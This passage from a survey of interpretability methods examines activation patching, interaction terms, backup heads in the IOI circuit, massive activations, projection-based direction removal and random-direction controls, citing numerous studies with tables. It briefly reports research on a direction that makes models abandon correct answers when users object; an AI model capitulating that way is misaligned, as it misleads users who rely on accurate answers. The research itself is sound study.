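Activation patching raises the same problem in another form. Let x be the original prompt and x′ an altered one. Y(x, x′) is the output when the network runs on x but one component, M, takes its value from x′. Noising M in the original run and denoising it in the altered run have these effects:

noising effect = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′)

denoising effect = Y(x′, x) − Y(x′, x′)

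Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, relate these to mediation analysis, which studies how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In their terms, noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE) and denoising the pure indirect effect (PIE). Usage varies, and Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect in 2001 corresponds to denoising. Subtracting one from the other gives

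NIE − PIE = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′) − Y(x′, x) + Y(x′, x′) = INT

so NIE = PIE + INT. The interaction term, INT, says how much more M's value matters when the rest of the network is processing the original prompt.

In the earlier example, y = max(a, b), suppose both components are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Noising a has no effect because b is still 1, but denoising a has an effect of 1 because b is 0, so INT is −1. The interaction in the first table was +1. Both measures compare a joint effect with the sum of the separate effects, but the one in the table is calculated by removing components from the intact network, and INT by restoring them in the altered run. Redundancy makes the interaction positive when components are removed and negative when they are restored.

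The size of INT depends on how the later layers respond. Let Ψ(z) be the output as a function of the residual stream z at the point where M writes to it. Switching from the altered to the original prompt changes M's output by δ_M, and changes everything that reaches this point without passing through M by δ_B. If z′ is the stream on the altered prompt, then

INT = Ψ(z′ + δ_M + δ_B) − Ψ(z′ + δ_M) − Ψ(z′ + δ_B) + Ψ(z′)

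The four states are the corners of a parallelogram. The expression measures how much the effect of moving along one side changes as we move along the other, so it equals the integral of a second derivative over the parallelogram. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · K

where K is the greatest curvature of Ψ there, defined as the spectral norm of its matrix of second derivatives. In one dimension, let Ψ(z) = z², z′ = 0, δ_M = 1 and δ_B = 2. INT is 9 − 1 − 4 + 0 = 4, which equals 1 · 2 · 2 because the second derivative is 2 everywhere. If Ψ is linear, INT is zero.

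### Rankings that disagree

The bound implies that noising and denoising should agree when the two prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking every attention head on each measure.

| Task | Altered prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
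| IOI | three different names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | three different names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | first year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Individual heads in the IOI circuit illustrate the cause of the disagreement. These figures are in units of logit difference, for GPT-2 small with three-name prompts.

| Head | Role | NIE | PIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 0.29 | 2.58 | −2.28 |
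| 9.6 | Name mover | −0.47 | 1.09 | −1.56 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 1.21 | −0.02 | 1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 1.08 | 0.02 | 1.06 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.25 | −1.61 | 0.37 |

Head 9.9 ranks first of all 144 heads under denoising but 12th under noising. Noising head 9.6 alone even raises the logit difference, so this name mover ranks near the bottom. Denoising, however, almost misses the induction heads, because restoring their output does little in a three-name prompt, where there is no repeated name for later heads to avoid. Using either measure alone would therefore leave out a different part of the circuit.

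Choosing more similar prompts reduces the disagreement but can hide part of the mechanism. When the two names are swapped, both prompts contain a repeated name, and noising no longer ranks any of the four induction heads in its top 26. Networks built for testing can also hide the problem. Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into transformer weights, keeps the program's variables in separate directions of the stream. In 99 of 129 networks compiled this way, INT was zero for every component and every pair of inputs. A circuit-finding method that works on compiled networks may therefore never have been tested on interactions.

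### Interactions between groups

When researchers noise several components together, the total effect is the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit have about 67 million such subsets, so it isn't practical to work out a group's effect by measuring every term.

Comparing whole groups of heads takes less compute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the circuit's 26 heads, the 118 heads outside it, and both groups together with values from three-name prompts.

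| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

No single number can describe the importance of the heads outside the circuit, because their effect depends on whether the circuit is intact. When it is intact, ablating these heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help the model choose the right name. When the circuit has already been ablated, ablating them raises the logit difference by about 1.08, so they were pushing the model towards the wrong name. On 860 of 1,000 prompts, ablating all the heads did less damage than ablating only the circuit.

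MLP layers can also interact. On the greater-than task, the score was the average logit of the valid year endings minus that of the invalid ones. Setting MLP layer 1 of GPT-2 small to its mean lowered this score by 0.374, and doing the same to layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both layers lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. The excess was similar under resampling, at 0.194, so with either ablation method, each layer partly compensates for the loss of the other.

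### States that single patches do not reach

Some interactions leave no trace in experiments that patch one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, study the reachable states of an experiment, meaning the internal states that its interventions produce. Suppose component B copies component A, and both are 1 on the original prompt. Two hypotheses about the output are

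Y₁ = a + b

Y₂ = a + b + 5(a − 1)(b − a)

| Edit | (a, b) | Y₁ | Y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| A set to 3, B recomputed | (3, 3) | 6 | 6 |
| B set to 4 | (1, 4) | 5 | 5 |
| A set to 3 and B set to 4 | (3, 4) | 7 | 17 |

Patching A also changes B, so b = a. Patching B leaves A at its original value, so a = 1. The extra term in Y₂ is zero in both cases, so patching one component at a time cannot distinguish the hypotheses.

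For linear connections like this one, Kadu and colleagues calculate how much single patches leave hidden among polynomials of degree three or less. Ten numbers specify such a polynomial in two variables, and single patches can determine only seven, so 30% stays hidden. With five components, 71.4% stays hidden. Less stays hidden when the connection is nonlinear. In the paper's idealised cases, a connection through normalisation leaves only terms of degree five or more hidden, and a softmax connection leaves no polynomial hidden.

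In 185 runs on trained networks (GPT-2 small and two larger Qwen models), single patches could in principle distinguish every pair of cubic hypotheses. But in 171 of these runs, the mean square of the interaction term predicted from the connection was more than ten times as large on states from joint patches as on states from single patches. Single patching therefore gives weak evidence about such terms, even when it can in principle detect them.

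A direct test needs four measurements. Let u be a replacement output for an upstream head, v a replacement for a downstream head, and u₀ and v₀ their normal outputs. With both heads' outputs forced to the stated values,

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, v₀) − Y(u₀, v) + Y(u₀, v₀)

T is how much the downstream head's effect changes when the upstream head changes. Ordinary single patching generally doesn't measure either of the first two terms, because when it patches the upstream head, it lets the downstream head recompute instead of holding that head's value at v₀ or v.

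Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the connection from S-inhibition heads to name movers in the IOI circuit. In the median run, the root-mean-square change in the name mover's effect across the tested states was 2.62% of the effect's typical size. The largest change within a run had a median of 17.4%. A cubic model fitted only to single patches predicted T with a median error of 7.45 logits, compared with 0.010 for always guessing zero. The extra measurements were needed to show that the effect is nearly constant.

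A replication on 24 new prompts met both of its preregistered limits on the size of the change. A planned comparison with heads that have no known role in the task was inconclusive, mostly because those heads' effects were too close to rounding error. Kadu and colleagues therefore treat the overall result as exploratory.

The test also leaves out the main way these heads influence each other. S-inhibition heads change where name movers attend, and hence what they write, but the experiment holds the name movers' outputs fixed. A small T is therefore compatible with the large interactions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured when they let later heads recompute. For instance, they found that ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by head 10.7, from 1.25 to 0.62. Together, the two results suggest that interactions in this circuit arise more from one head changing another's output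 than from how the outputs combine afterwards.

### When a larger ablation restores the answer

Removing more components does not always do more damage. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, ranked neurons and attention channels by how much they directly supported the model's predicted token, then zeroed the first one, the first two, and so on. In four models, 11% to 28% of the predictions that changed at some point returned to the original answer when more components were zeroed. Each model had only 25 to 37 changed predictions, of which four to seven returned to the original answer.

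A small example shows how this can happen. Three components directly support the right answer, contributing a = 2, b = 1 and c = 0.5. A later component supports a rival answer and contributes −2b. The network gives the right answer if the total is positive.

| Removed | a | b | c | Later component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | 1.5 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
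| a and b | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing component a loses the answer, and removing component b as well restores it. Component b supports the answer directly, but it supports the rival answer even more through the later component.

Oskin attributes such reversals to self-repair, noting that components often share the same inputs, but the example shows that reversals can occur without any interaction. Removing a weakens the prediction by 2, removing b strengthens it by 1, and removing both weakens it by 1, which is the sum of the separate effects. A reversal therefore does not establish that a backup has taken over. Reversals also cause problems for search methods that rely on a changed prediction staying changed as more components are ablated. When Oskin used repeated halving to find the smallest ablation that changes a prediction, the result exceeded the true minimum by as many as 25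 components.

### Which heads back up the name movers?

After ablating the name movers, Wang and colleagues classed as backups the eight heads outside the other groups whose direct effect exceeded 2%, a threshold they called arbitrary. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much ablating each of the eight lowers the logit difference, before and after ablating all three name movers.

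| Head | Behaviour | Effect before | Effect after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
| 10.1 | like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| 10.10 | like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| 10.2 | attends equally to both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| 11.9 | attends equally to both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
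| 9.7 | attends to S2 and lowers its logit | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| 11.2 | attends more to S1 and favours it | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

Three of the four heads that resemble name movers have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. More than half of the total change comes from head 11.2, which harms performance in the intact network but improves it after the name movers are ablated.

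These results agree with those of Gong and colleagues about the eight heads as a group. Gong and colleagues found that the heads recover much of the lost logit difference, and in their experiment the average effect rose from 0.046 to 0.102. In the table, it rises from 0.056 to 0.188. The two experiments differ on which heads count as backups, and that depends on the method.

| Experiment | Replacement for removed heads | What counts as a backup's response |
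|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | mean over three-name prompts | large direct effect after the ablation |
| Gong and colleagues | zero | growth in total effect on all logits |
| Vaidyanathan and colleagues | output on a three-name prompt | growth in total effect on the logit difference |

The replacement value could matter, because a three-name prompt supplies the name movers with wrong names, while zero supplies no name. A backup that responds to missing output might react only to zero. But conditional co-ablation recovered the documented backups about equally well with all four replacements tested (AUC 0.941 for zero, 0.974 for means, 0.961 for resampling and 0.963 for Gaussian noise). The replacement is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, though this isn't ruled out, because the resampled values came from other IOI prompts and not from three-name ones.

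The choice between direct and total effects probably matters more. A backup may write more of the right name while later heads cancel the increase, so its direct effect grows but its total effect does not. Gong and colleagues' figures are consistent with this, since the backups' combined direct contribution rose by 1.11 but the sum of their individual total effects rose by only about 0.45. Some of that gap may also come from backups compensating for one another. With the name movers already ablated, ablating all eight backups together had an effect of 1.02, compared with about 0.82 for the sum of the single ablations.

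The output measure also differs. Less than 1% of each backup's effect, as measured by conditional co-ablation, concerned the difference between the two names. A head can therefore score highly because it changes other parts of the prediction. "Backup name mover" is a reasonable label for the heads that Wang and colleagues found by direct effects, but it doesn't establish that each one preserves the choice of name. The best candidates for doing so, judged by total effect, are heads 10.2, 11.2 and, to a lesser extent, 10.6.

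### Whether a dormant backup belongs in the explanation

In the network y = max(a, b), both components output 1 and either is enough, so there is no reason to include one in an explanation and leave out the other. The choice is harder when a component outputs nothing until another fails. Suppose the output is a + b, where b = 1 − a and a is 1 on every ordinary input. As in the first network, removing a or b alone leaves the output unchanged and removing both lowers it by 1, but here b outputs 0 whenever the network is intact.

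One argument for leaving b out is that a description that mentions only a gives the right output on every natural input, and the state in which b acts may be off distribution. Including b would also justify including many other components. Which ones act depends on what the researcher removes and what replaces it, so the list would reflect the experiment as much as the network. In conditional co-ablation, for example, removing the S-inhibition heads instead of the name movers gave a ranking that matched the documented backups much less closely, with an AUC of 0.688.

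The argument for including b is that an explanation should predict what happens when parts of the network change. Someone who wants to delete a behaviour needs to know about b, because removing a alone will leave the behaviour in place. Researchers also usually infer what a component does from the effect of removing it. Without b in the account, they would take the unchanged output as evidence that a does nothing, and so get the intact network wrong too.

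Oskin also gives a reason to doubt that there is a single main circuit, with other components serving only as backups. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, Oskin searched for small sets of components that could produce a prediction when everything else at that position was set to zero. Two searches from different starting points usually both succeeded, but in about a fifth of those cases the two sets had no component in common. Zeroing almost everything may have activated some of these components, so the intact model may not use all of the sets. Still, finding one sufficient set does not show that the model relies on it.

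The real backup name movers already contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact network, so they are not strictly dormant. They also respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output by only a quarter, the average effect of ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062. If the name movers vary by that much between ordinary prompts, the backups compensate for them in normal use, and an explanation of the intact network should include them. A component like b acts only in states that no natural input produces, so it is needed only to explain how the network responds to damage. To tell which description fits a given head, a researcher could look for ordinary prompts on which the name movers are weak and test whether ablating the head has a larger effect on those prompts.

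## Breakdown after removal: large constant activations and projected directions

An ablation can ruin a model's output even if the removed part did nothing specific to the task. The part may supply a constant that later layers need on every input, and they all work badly without it. Performance then collapses on every task, whereas losing a single function should do limited damage. A researcher who tests only one task can't distinguish general damage from the loss of a specific function, and may wrongly conclude that the part has a role specific to that task.

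### Massive activations

The clearest cases involve a few activations in the residual stream. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, they found at most four among the roughly 40,000 activations that a short text produces at one layer. These were always in the same two entries of the residual stream vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. The massive activations appeared abruptly in layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30.

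Sun and colleagues set these activations to fixed values at the layer where they first appear and recomputed the rest of the model. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 5 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between five equally likely tokens. The results on Wikipedia text were as follows.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
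| Llama 2 7B | 5.47 | infinite | 5.47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.88 | 5,729 | 4.88 |

Zeroing these activations also cut Llama 2 7B's average score on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%, roughly chance level. Replacing them with their means is harmless because they hardly vary. Over 100 texts, the largest activation had a mean of 2,557 and a standard deviation of 141, so zero is about 18 standard deviations from its usual value. The model depends on these near-constant values, but they carry almost no information about the text.

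As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed an equal number of median-sized activations, which did no harm. However, this edit was thousands of times smaller. Replacing the large activations with their mean is a more informative comparison because it edits the same entries.

### How a few constants affect later layers

Normalisation spreads the damage to the rest of the vector. Llama 2 divides each vector by the root mean square of its 4,096 entries. Suppose that two entries take their average values of 2,557 and −1,507, and that all the others have a magnitude of 0.2. The divisor is then

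√((2,557² + 1,507²)/4,096) ≈ 46

and each ordinary entry shrinks from 0.2 to about 0.004. With the two large entries at zero, the divisor is 0.2 and each ordinary entry becomes 1. Zeroing two numbers has made all the others about 230 times as large as usual in the input to the next layer.

The constants also affect attention. In the intact model, the two large entries dominate the normalised vector, so the token's key and value are nearly the same on every input. Sun and colleagues found that this key usually gets a slightly positive attention score before the softmax, while most other keys get negative ones. Later tokens therefore attend mostly to this token, which researchers call an attention sink. The heads copy almost the same vector from the sink at every position, so that vector acts as a bias, a constant that a layer adds whatever the input.

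A sink is useful because attention weights must sum to one, even when a head has little to copy. Suppose the sink scores 1 and nine ordinary tokens score −3 each. The sink gets 86% of the attention and the other tokens share 14%. If zeroing lowers the sink's score to −3, all ten tokens get 10% each, and the ordinary tokens' share rises to 90%. The head now copies over six times as much from them, although those tokens haven't changed.

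Sun and colleagues tested this account by training a small GPT-2 model with an extra learned key and value in every attention head to supply the bias directly. The model performed as well as the standard one and did not develop massive activations.

Later work found a weaker link between massive activations and sinks. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that changes to a model's design or training can suppress either one without the other, and without hurting performance. It attributes their usual overlap to the standard choice of normalisation and training recipe. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), weakening the gradients that pass through attention values suppressed the massive activations but not the sinks. According to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026), their relative timing also varies by model, with massive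 activations arising two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia, and in the same layer in Llama. A collapse after zeroing massive activations is therefore not in itself evidence that the model has lost its sinks.

Massive activations also occur in networks that have no attention at all, as Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found. They propose that a massive activation keeps later neurons away from the point where they switch on or off. For a neuron with weights w and bias b, the distance of a state x from that point is

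|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If w = (1, 1), b = 0 and x = (50, −0.5), the neuron's input is 49.5, so a small change in x will not switch the neuron off. Setting the first entry of x to zero lowers the input to −0.5 and switches the neuron off. Raising the input by 0.6 would then switch it back on.

They tested this in a small GPT model trained on Shakespeare. Zeroing the four largest activations cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0% and nearly quadrupled the number of such switching points close to the state. Zeroing four random activations left both measures almost unchanged. In Pythia 160M, zeroing the six largest activations cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%, while zeroing six random ones cut it to 40.6%. Like the earlier random control, these are weak controls because their edits are much smaller.

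### Models that survive zeroing

Zeroing massive activations does not ruin every model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. They included the special token that normally opens a text, and their figures for Llama 2 7B differ from those above.

| Model | Intact | Set to zero | Set to mean |
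|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 102 | 8.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

In GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT 6.7B, perplexity changed by less than 1%. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had no massive activations to remove. Owen and colleagues also found that supplying the attention bias directly fails to prevent massive activations in some designs.

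Missing information alone can't explain the highest perplexities. A model that spread its probability evenly over its vocabulary would have a perplexity equal to the vocabulary's size, about 256,000 for Gemma. After zeroing, Gemma 7B gave the right tokens far less probability than an even spread would, so it was concentrating its probability on wrong ones. In Li and Janson's terms, most of this damage is spoofing rather than deletion.

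Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would break, but they noticed a weak tendency toward more damage in models whose massive activations rise within a few layers, stay constant and fall quickly near the end. In Falcon 2 11B the activations grow in several steps, and zeroing them does little harm, possibly because the experiment zeroes them only where they first appear and later steps can restore much of the constant. If so, the small effect doesn't show that the model can do without the constant.

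### Removing a direction by projection

Researchers often want to remove a direction in the residual stream rather than a single entry. The direction might encode a concept, or whether the model is about to behave in a certain way. If h is the state and u is a vector of length 1 along the direction, projection replaces h with

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Projection removes h·u, the component of h along u, since h′·u = h·u − (h·u)(u·u) = 0, and leaves h unchanged in every direction perpendicular to u. It is therefore zero ablation of one coordinate, after a rotation that makes u one of the axes. Like zero ablation, it can do damage if that coordinate is normally far from zero.

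To see how, split each state into the mean m of all states and a deviation d, and let c = m·u. Then

h′ = h − (d·u)u − cu

The term (d·u)u varies between inputs, so subtracting it removes the information the direction carries. Subtracting cu, which is the same for every input, removes no information but moves every state by the same amount. If c is large compared with the usual variation along u, all the new states are off distribution.

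Centring the projection on the mean avoids this shift:

h − ((h − m)·u)u = h − (d·u)u

Like mean ablation, this version sets the component along u to c instead of zero. LEACE, a concept-erasure method published by Belrose and colleagues in 2023, also centres its projection on the mean. Its projection prevents any linear classifier from recovering the concept, while changing the states as little as possible on average.

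The choice of mean matters if u overlaps with a massive activation. If an entry is 2,500 at the first of 100 tokens and close to zero at the rest, its mean over all positions is about 25, a value it doesn't take at any position. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by computing separate means for the first token and for later ones.

### A constant bias on token scores

The effect of the shift is easiest to calculate at the end of the network. Let w_t be the unembedding column for token t, and let S and S′ be the final normalisation's divisors before and after the projection. I​f the intact score of token t is w_t·h/S, its new score is

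(S/S′) × (intact score) − (d·u)(w_t·u)/S′ − c(w_t·u)/S′

The last term depends on the input only through S′, so for a given token it is a nearly constant bias. It lowers the scores of tokens whose columns point along u and raises those of tokens whose columns point the other way.

The projection also shortens the state, because |h′|² = |h|² − (h·u)². Root-mean-square normalisation then scales up the remaining part by a factor of S/S′ = |h|/|h′|. Suppose the state always has a component of 6 along u and a perpendicular part of length 8, so its length is 10. Projection reduces the length to 8, so S/S′ is 1.25. The table uses S = 1 and S′ = 0.8. The model should produce "Paris" at one step and "river" at another.

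| Token | w_t·u | Step 1, intact | Step 1, projected | Step 2, intact | Step 2, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0 | 3 | 3.75 | 0 | 0 |
| "river" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3.75 |
| "the" | −1 | −1 | 6.25 | −1 | 6.25 |

In the intact model, the right word leads "the" by 4 at each step. Rescaling increases this lead to 5, but the shift adds 7.5 to the score of "the", so "the" now scores higher at both steps. The direction u carried no information, because the component along it was always 6. A centred projection would leave every score in the table unchanged.

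During generation, the model applies the same edit at every new token, so the bias is present each time. If it exceeds the largest lead in score that other tokens normally have over the ones it favors, the same few tokens keep getting the highest score. A smaller bias might be enough to start a loop, because induction heads raise the score of whatever followed the current word the last time it appeared. Once a phrase has repeated a few times, they make another repetition more likely.

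The formula is exact only for an edit just before the final normalisation. After an earlier edit, later layers can transform the shift in ways that depend on the input. Still, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, observed a nearly uniform bias from early edits. They added a vector to the stream of Llama 3.1 8B while it read a sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. The strongest injection at the first layer raised the score of "YES" relative to "NO" by 3.19 on this question, and by 3.22 on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999. The experiment measured only two tokens and added a vector instead of projecting one out, but subtracting cu also amounts to adding a fixed vector.

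A large shift doesn't always cause a collapse. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) added a vector to the residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B at layer 40, at every token position. The text remained fluent and on topic even when the vector's norm was about equal to the stream's. The effect depends on which scores the shift affects and how later layers process it.

Something other than the ablation can also cause repetition. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction that makes models give up a correct answer when a user objects. In Llama 3.1 8B, 13% of responses fell into repetition loops, 94 with the direction removed and 94 with it intact. The same weights produced loops in less than 1% of responses on other inference software. Without an unedited run on the same software, the loops could easily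 have been mistaken for damage from the projection.

### Directions that come back

If a researcher removes a direction at one layer, it can return, because every later layer can write to it. Suppose the first 20 layers have built up a component of 4 along u, and each of the next ten adds 0.5. The component would normally end at 9. If the researcher projects u out after layer 20, it falls to 0 and then climbs back to 5, even if the later layers write only what they would have written without the removal. They may also write more than usual, if they can recompute the missing information from other directions or other tokens.

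For this reason, Jalal-Kamali projected the direction out at all 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. This stops later layers from reading the direction, but it also removes the constant part of everything they write along it. A centred projection would need a separate mean for each layer.

Looped transformers, which run the same layers several times in one forward pass, show how information can return. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studied one called Ouro, which applies its 48 layers four times. On the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the first loop's states reflect only words such as "boots" and "footwear". From the second loop on, they also encode "Italy". Wang and Reid found each concept's direction by calculating how changes in one layer's state affect word scores later, averaged over many prompts.

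They then removed the direction for a concept in the prompt, but only during the second loop. All 42 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they instead removed the ten directions that best reconstructed each state, only six of the 42 stayed correct. Testing only one direction would have suggested that the second loop's content doesn't matter.

Wang and Reid attribute the difference to how the model passes information between loops. Training makes the state at the end of each loop readable as a prediction of the next word, and the following loop builds its own representation from that state. That loop can rebuild one missing concept from what is left, but not when ten directions are missing.

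In another experiment, Wang and Reid swapped one concept for another during the second loop only. In the runs where this failed to change the model's answer, the answer matching the new concept typically ranked seventh at the end of that loop and fell to 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first. Swapping the concept in all the remaining loops changed 38% of answers, compared with 21% for the second loop alone.

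The network can also counteract an added vector. Hahami and colleagues found that a vector injected into Llama 3.1 8B faded over the following layers. The angle between the disturbed and undisturbed states shrank towards zero, and their difference along the injected direction decayed exponentially.

The shrinking angle is weak evidence of correction, because the residual stream usually grows with depth. If a disturbance of length 5 is added at right angles to a stream of length 10, the cosine similarity between the original and disturbed streams is 0.89. If the stream grows to 50 and the disturbance stays the same, the similarity rises to 0.995. The decay along the injected direction is better evidence, since later layers must have written in the opposite direction. But the disturbance may have spread into other directions, and it can affect the output before it fades. When a vector was injected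 into one of ten sentences at an early layer, the model could name the right sentence up to 88% of the time.

An edit at a single layer can make a direction look less important than it is, because a removed direction may come back in later layers and an injected one may fade. But recovery is not guaranteed. Llama 2 did not recover when Sun and colleagues removed its massive activations at only one layer.

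### Random-direction controls

To check that an effect is specific to a direction, researchers often repeat the projection with a random direction. Jalal-Kamali ran this check on Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes asks for clarification instead of answering. The direction being tested was the difference between the model's average states before the two kinds of response. Jalal-Kamali fitted it on half of 100 prompts, tested it on the other half, then swapped the halves.

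| Prompts that led to a clarifying question | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Random direction removed | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |

The random projection did change the wording of 42 responses in the first test and 44 in the second. The two fitted directions were very similar (cosine 0.82). The behaviour responds more to the fitted direction than to an arbitrary one.

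The size of the fall may not measure how much the model normally relies on the direction. This model's stream has 8,192 entries, so a random direction typically captures about 1/√8,192, or 1.1%, of a state's length. A fitted direction may capture much more, especially if the mean has a large component along it. Removing the control direction may therefore change the state much less than removing the fitted one, even though the two directions have equal length.

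The constant shift could also push the model towards one of the two behaviours. Suppose the component along u averages 5 before a clarifying question and 3 before an answer. Projection sets it to 0, which is further towards answering than the average before an answer. This is a dose of −4 by the measure in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, since 0 is 4 below the midpoint and half the difference between the averages is 1. If the averages were −3 and −5 instead, the same projection would push the model towards asking questions. A centred projection would test the effect of losing the direction's information without this push, but Jalal-Kamali used an ordinary projection.

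Wang and Reid's control has a similar limitation. Removing ten directions for random words left 87% to 97% of answers intact in the three models they tested, so losing an arbitrary ten dimensions does little harm. But they chose the ten effective directions because these best reconstructed each state, so removing them probably changed the states more than removing the random-word directions did. A stricter control would remove unrelated directions that account for as much of each state's length.

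Aamir and Bin Adil instead compared directions of different quality. They scored each direction by how well it separated cases where the model kept its answer from cases where it gave way, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. They then projected each direction out at every layer.

| Model | Separation | Change in reversed answers (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
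| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |

They conclude that only a direction with strong separation has a causal effect. Three models are not much evidence for this, and the interval for the smallest includes an effect as large as the one in Qwen 7B. The weaker directions also come from other models, so they can't show what an arbitrary projection would do to Qwen 7B. Removing a random direction from that model would have been a more direct control. But the study does show that a direction can carry information about a behaviour without having much effect on it. The direction in Llama 8B separated the cases better than chance, yet the interval for its effect rules out a reduction as large as Qwen 7B's.

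### Ablation against retraining

Another way to measure a component's importance is to retrain the network without it. This measures how well the network could have learned to do without the component, whereas ablation measures how much worse an already trained network gets without it. A large gap between the two can be a sign that the ablation damaged something besides the component's own function.

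The tenfold gap that *Beyond receptive fields* found in sequence-labelling networks is an example. These networks assign an ancestry label to every position in simulated genetic data, where long stretches have the same label. Some of their blocks let each position use information from more distant positions. Normalisation inside each block pools statistics along the whole sequence, so deleting these blocks also removes part of a summary that all positions share.

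To isolate the cause, the paper changed only the normalisation. The losses are in percentage points of accuracy.

| Statistics pooled over | Loss after ablation | Loss after retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| each position separately | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| the whole sequence | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| groups of channels along the whole sequence | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

Ablation gives almost the same loss in every row, so it can't show that the blocks are nearly dispensable in the last two rows. A retrained network gets the summary from its remaining normalisation layers, but the ablated network can't because its weights depend on the old arrangement.

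The error can also create a false trend. In a smaller ablation, 79% of above-chance accuracy survived on the easiest task and 28% on the hardest. After retraining, the figures were 97% and 90%. A researcher who relied on ablation alone would have concluded that harder tasks need the long-range blocks much more than easier ones do.

Transformers do not have this path, but ablation can still break other mechanisms that many of their computations share, as the massive activations show. Retraining is rarely practical for a large language model, and it would not show how the original model works, since the retrained model may learn a different method. Li and Janson's optimal ablation is a partial substitute for retraining because it adapts the replacement value but does not change the weights.

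### Following one branch of a rule

An ablation can also leave a network working normally but applying the wrong rule. Suppose a model reads dates as day-first or month-first depending on a label. Both "day-first: 03/04" and "month-first: 04/03" should give 3 April. The model reads the date as day-first if a score is positive and as month-first if it is negative. The score is 3 on the first input and −1 on the second.

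If one component carries the whole difference between two inputs, removing it makes the model give both the same score. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* calls this conditional collapse. The model then consistently gets one input right and the other wrong, rather than making errors at random. Which input it gets wrong depends on the constant part of the component's output.

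| Component's output on the two inputs | Rest of the network | Scores after zeroing | Scores with the component at its mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 5 and 1 | −2 | −2 and −2 | 1 and 1 |

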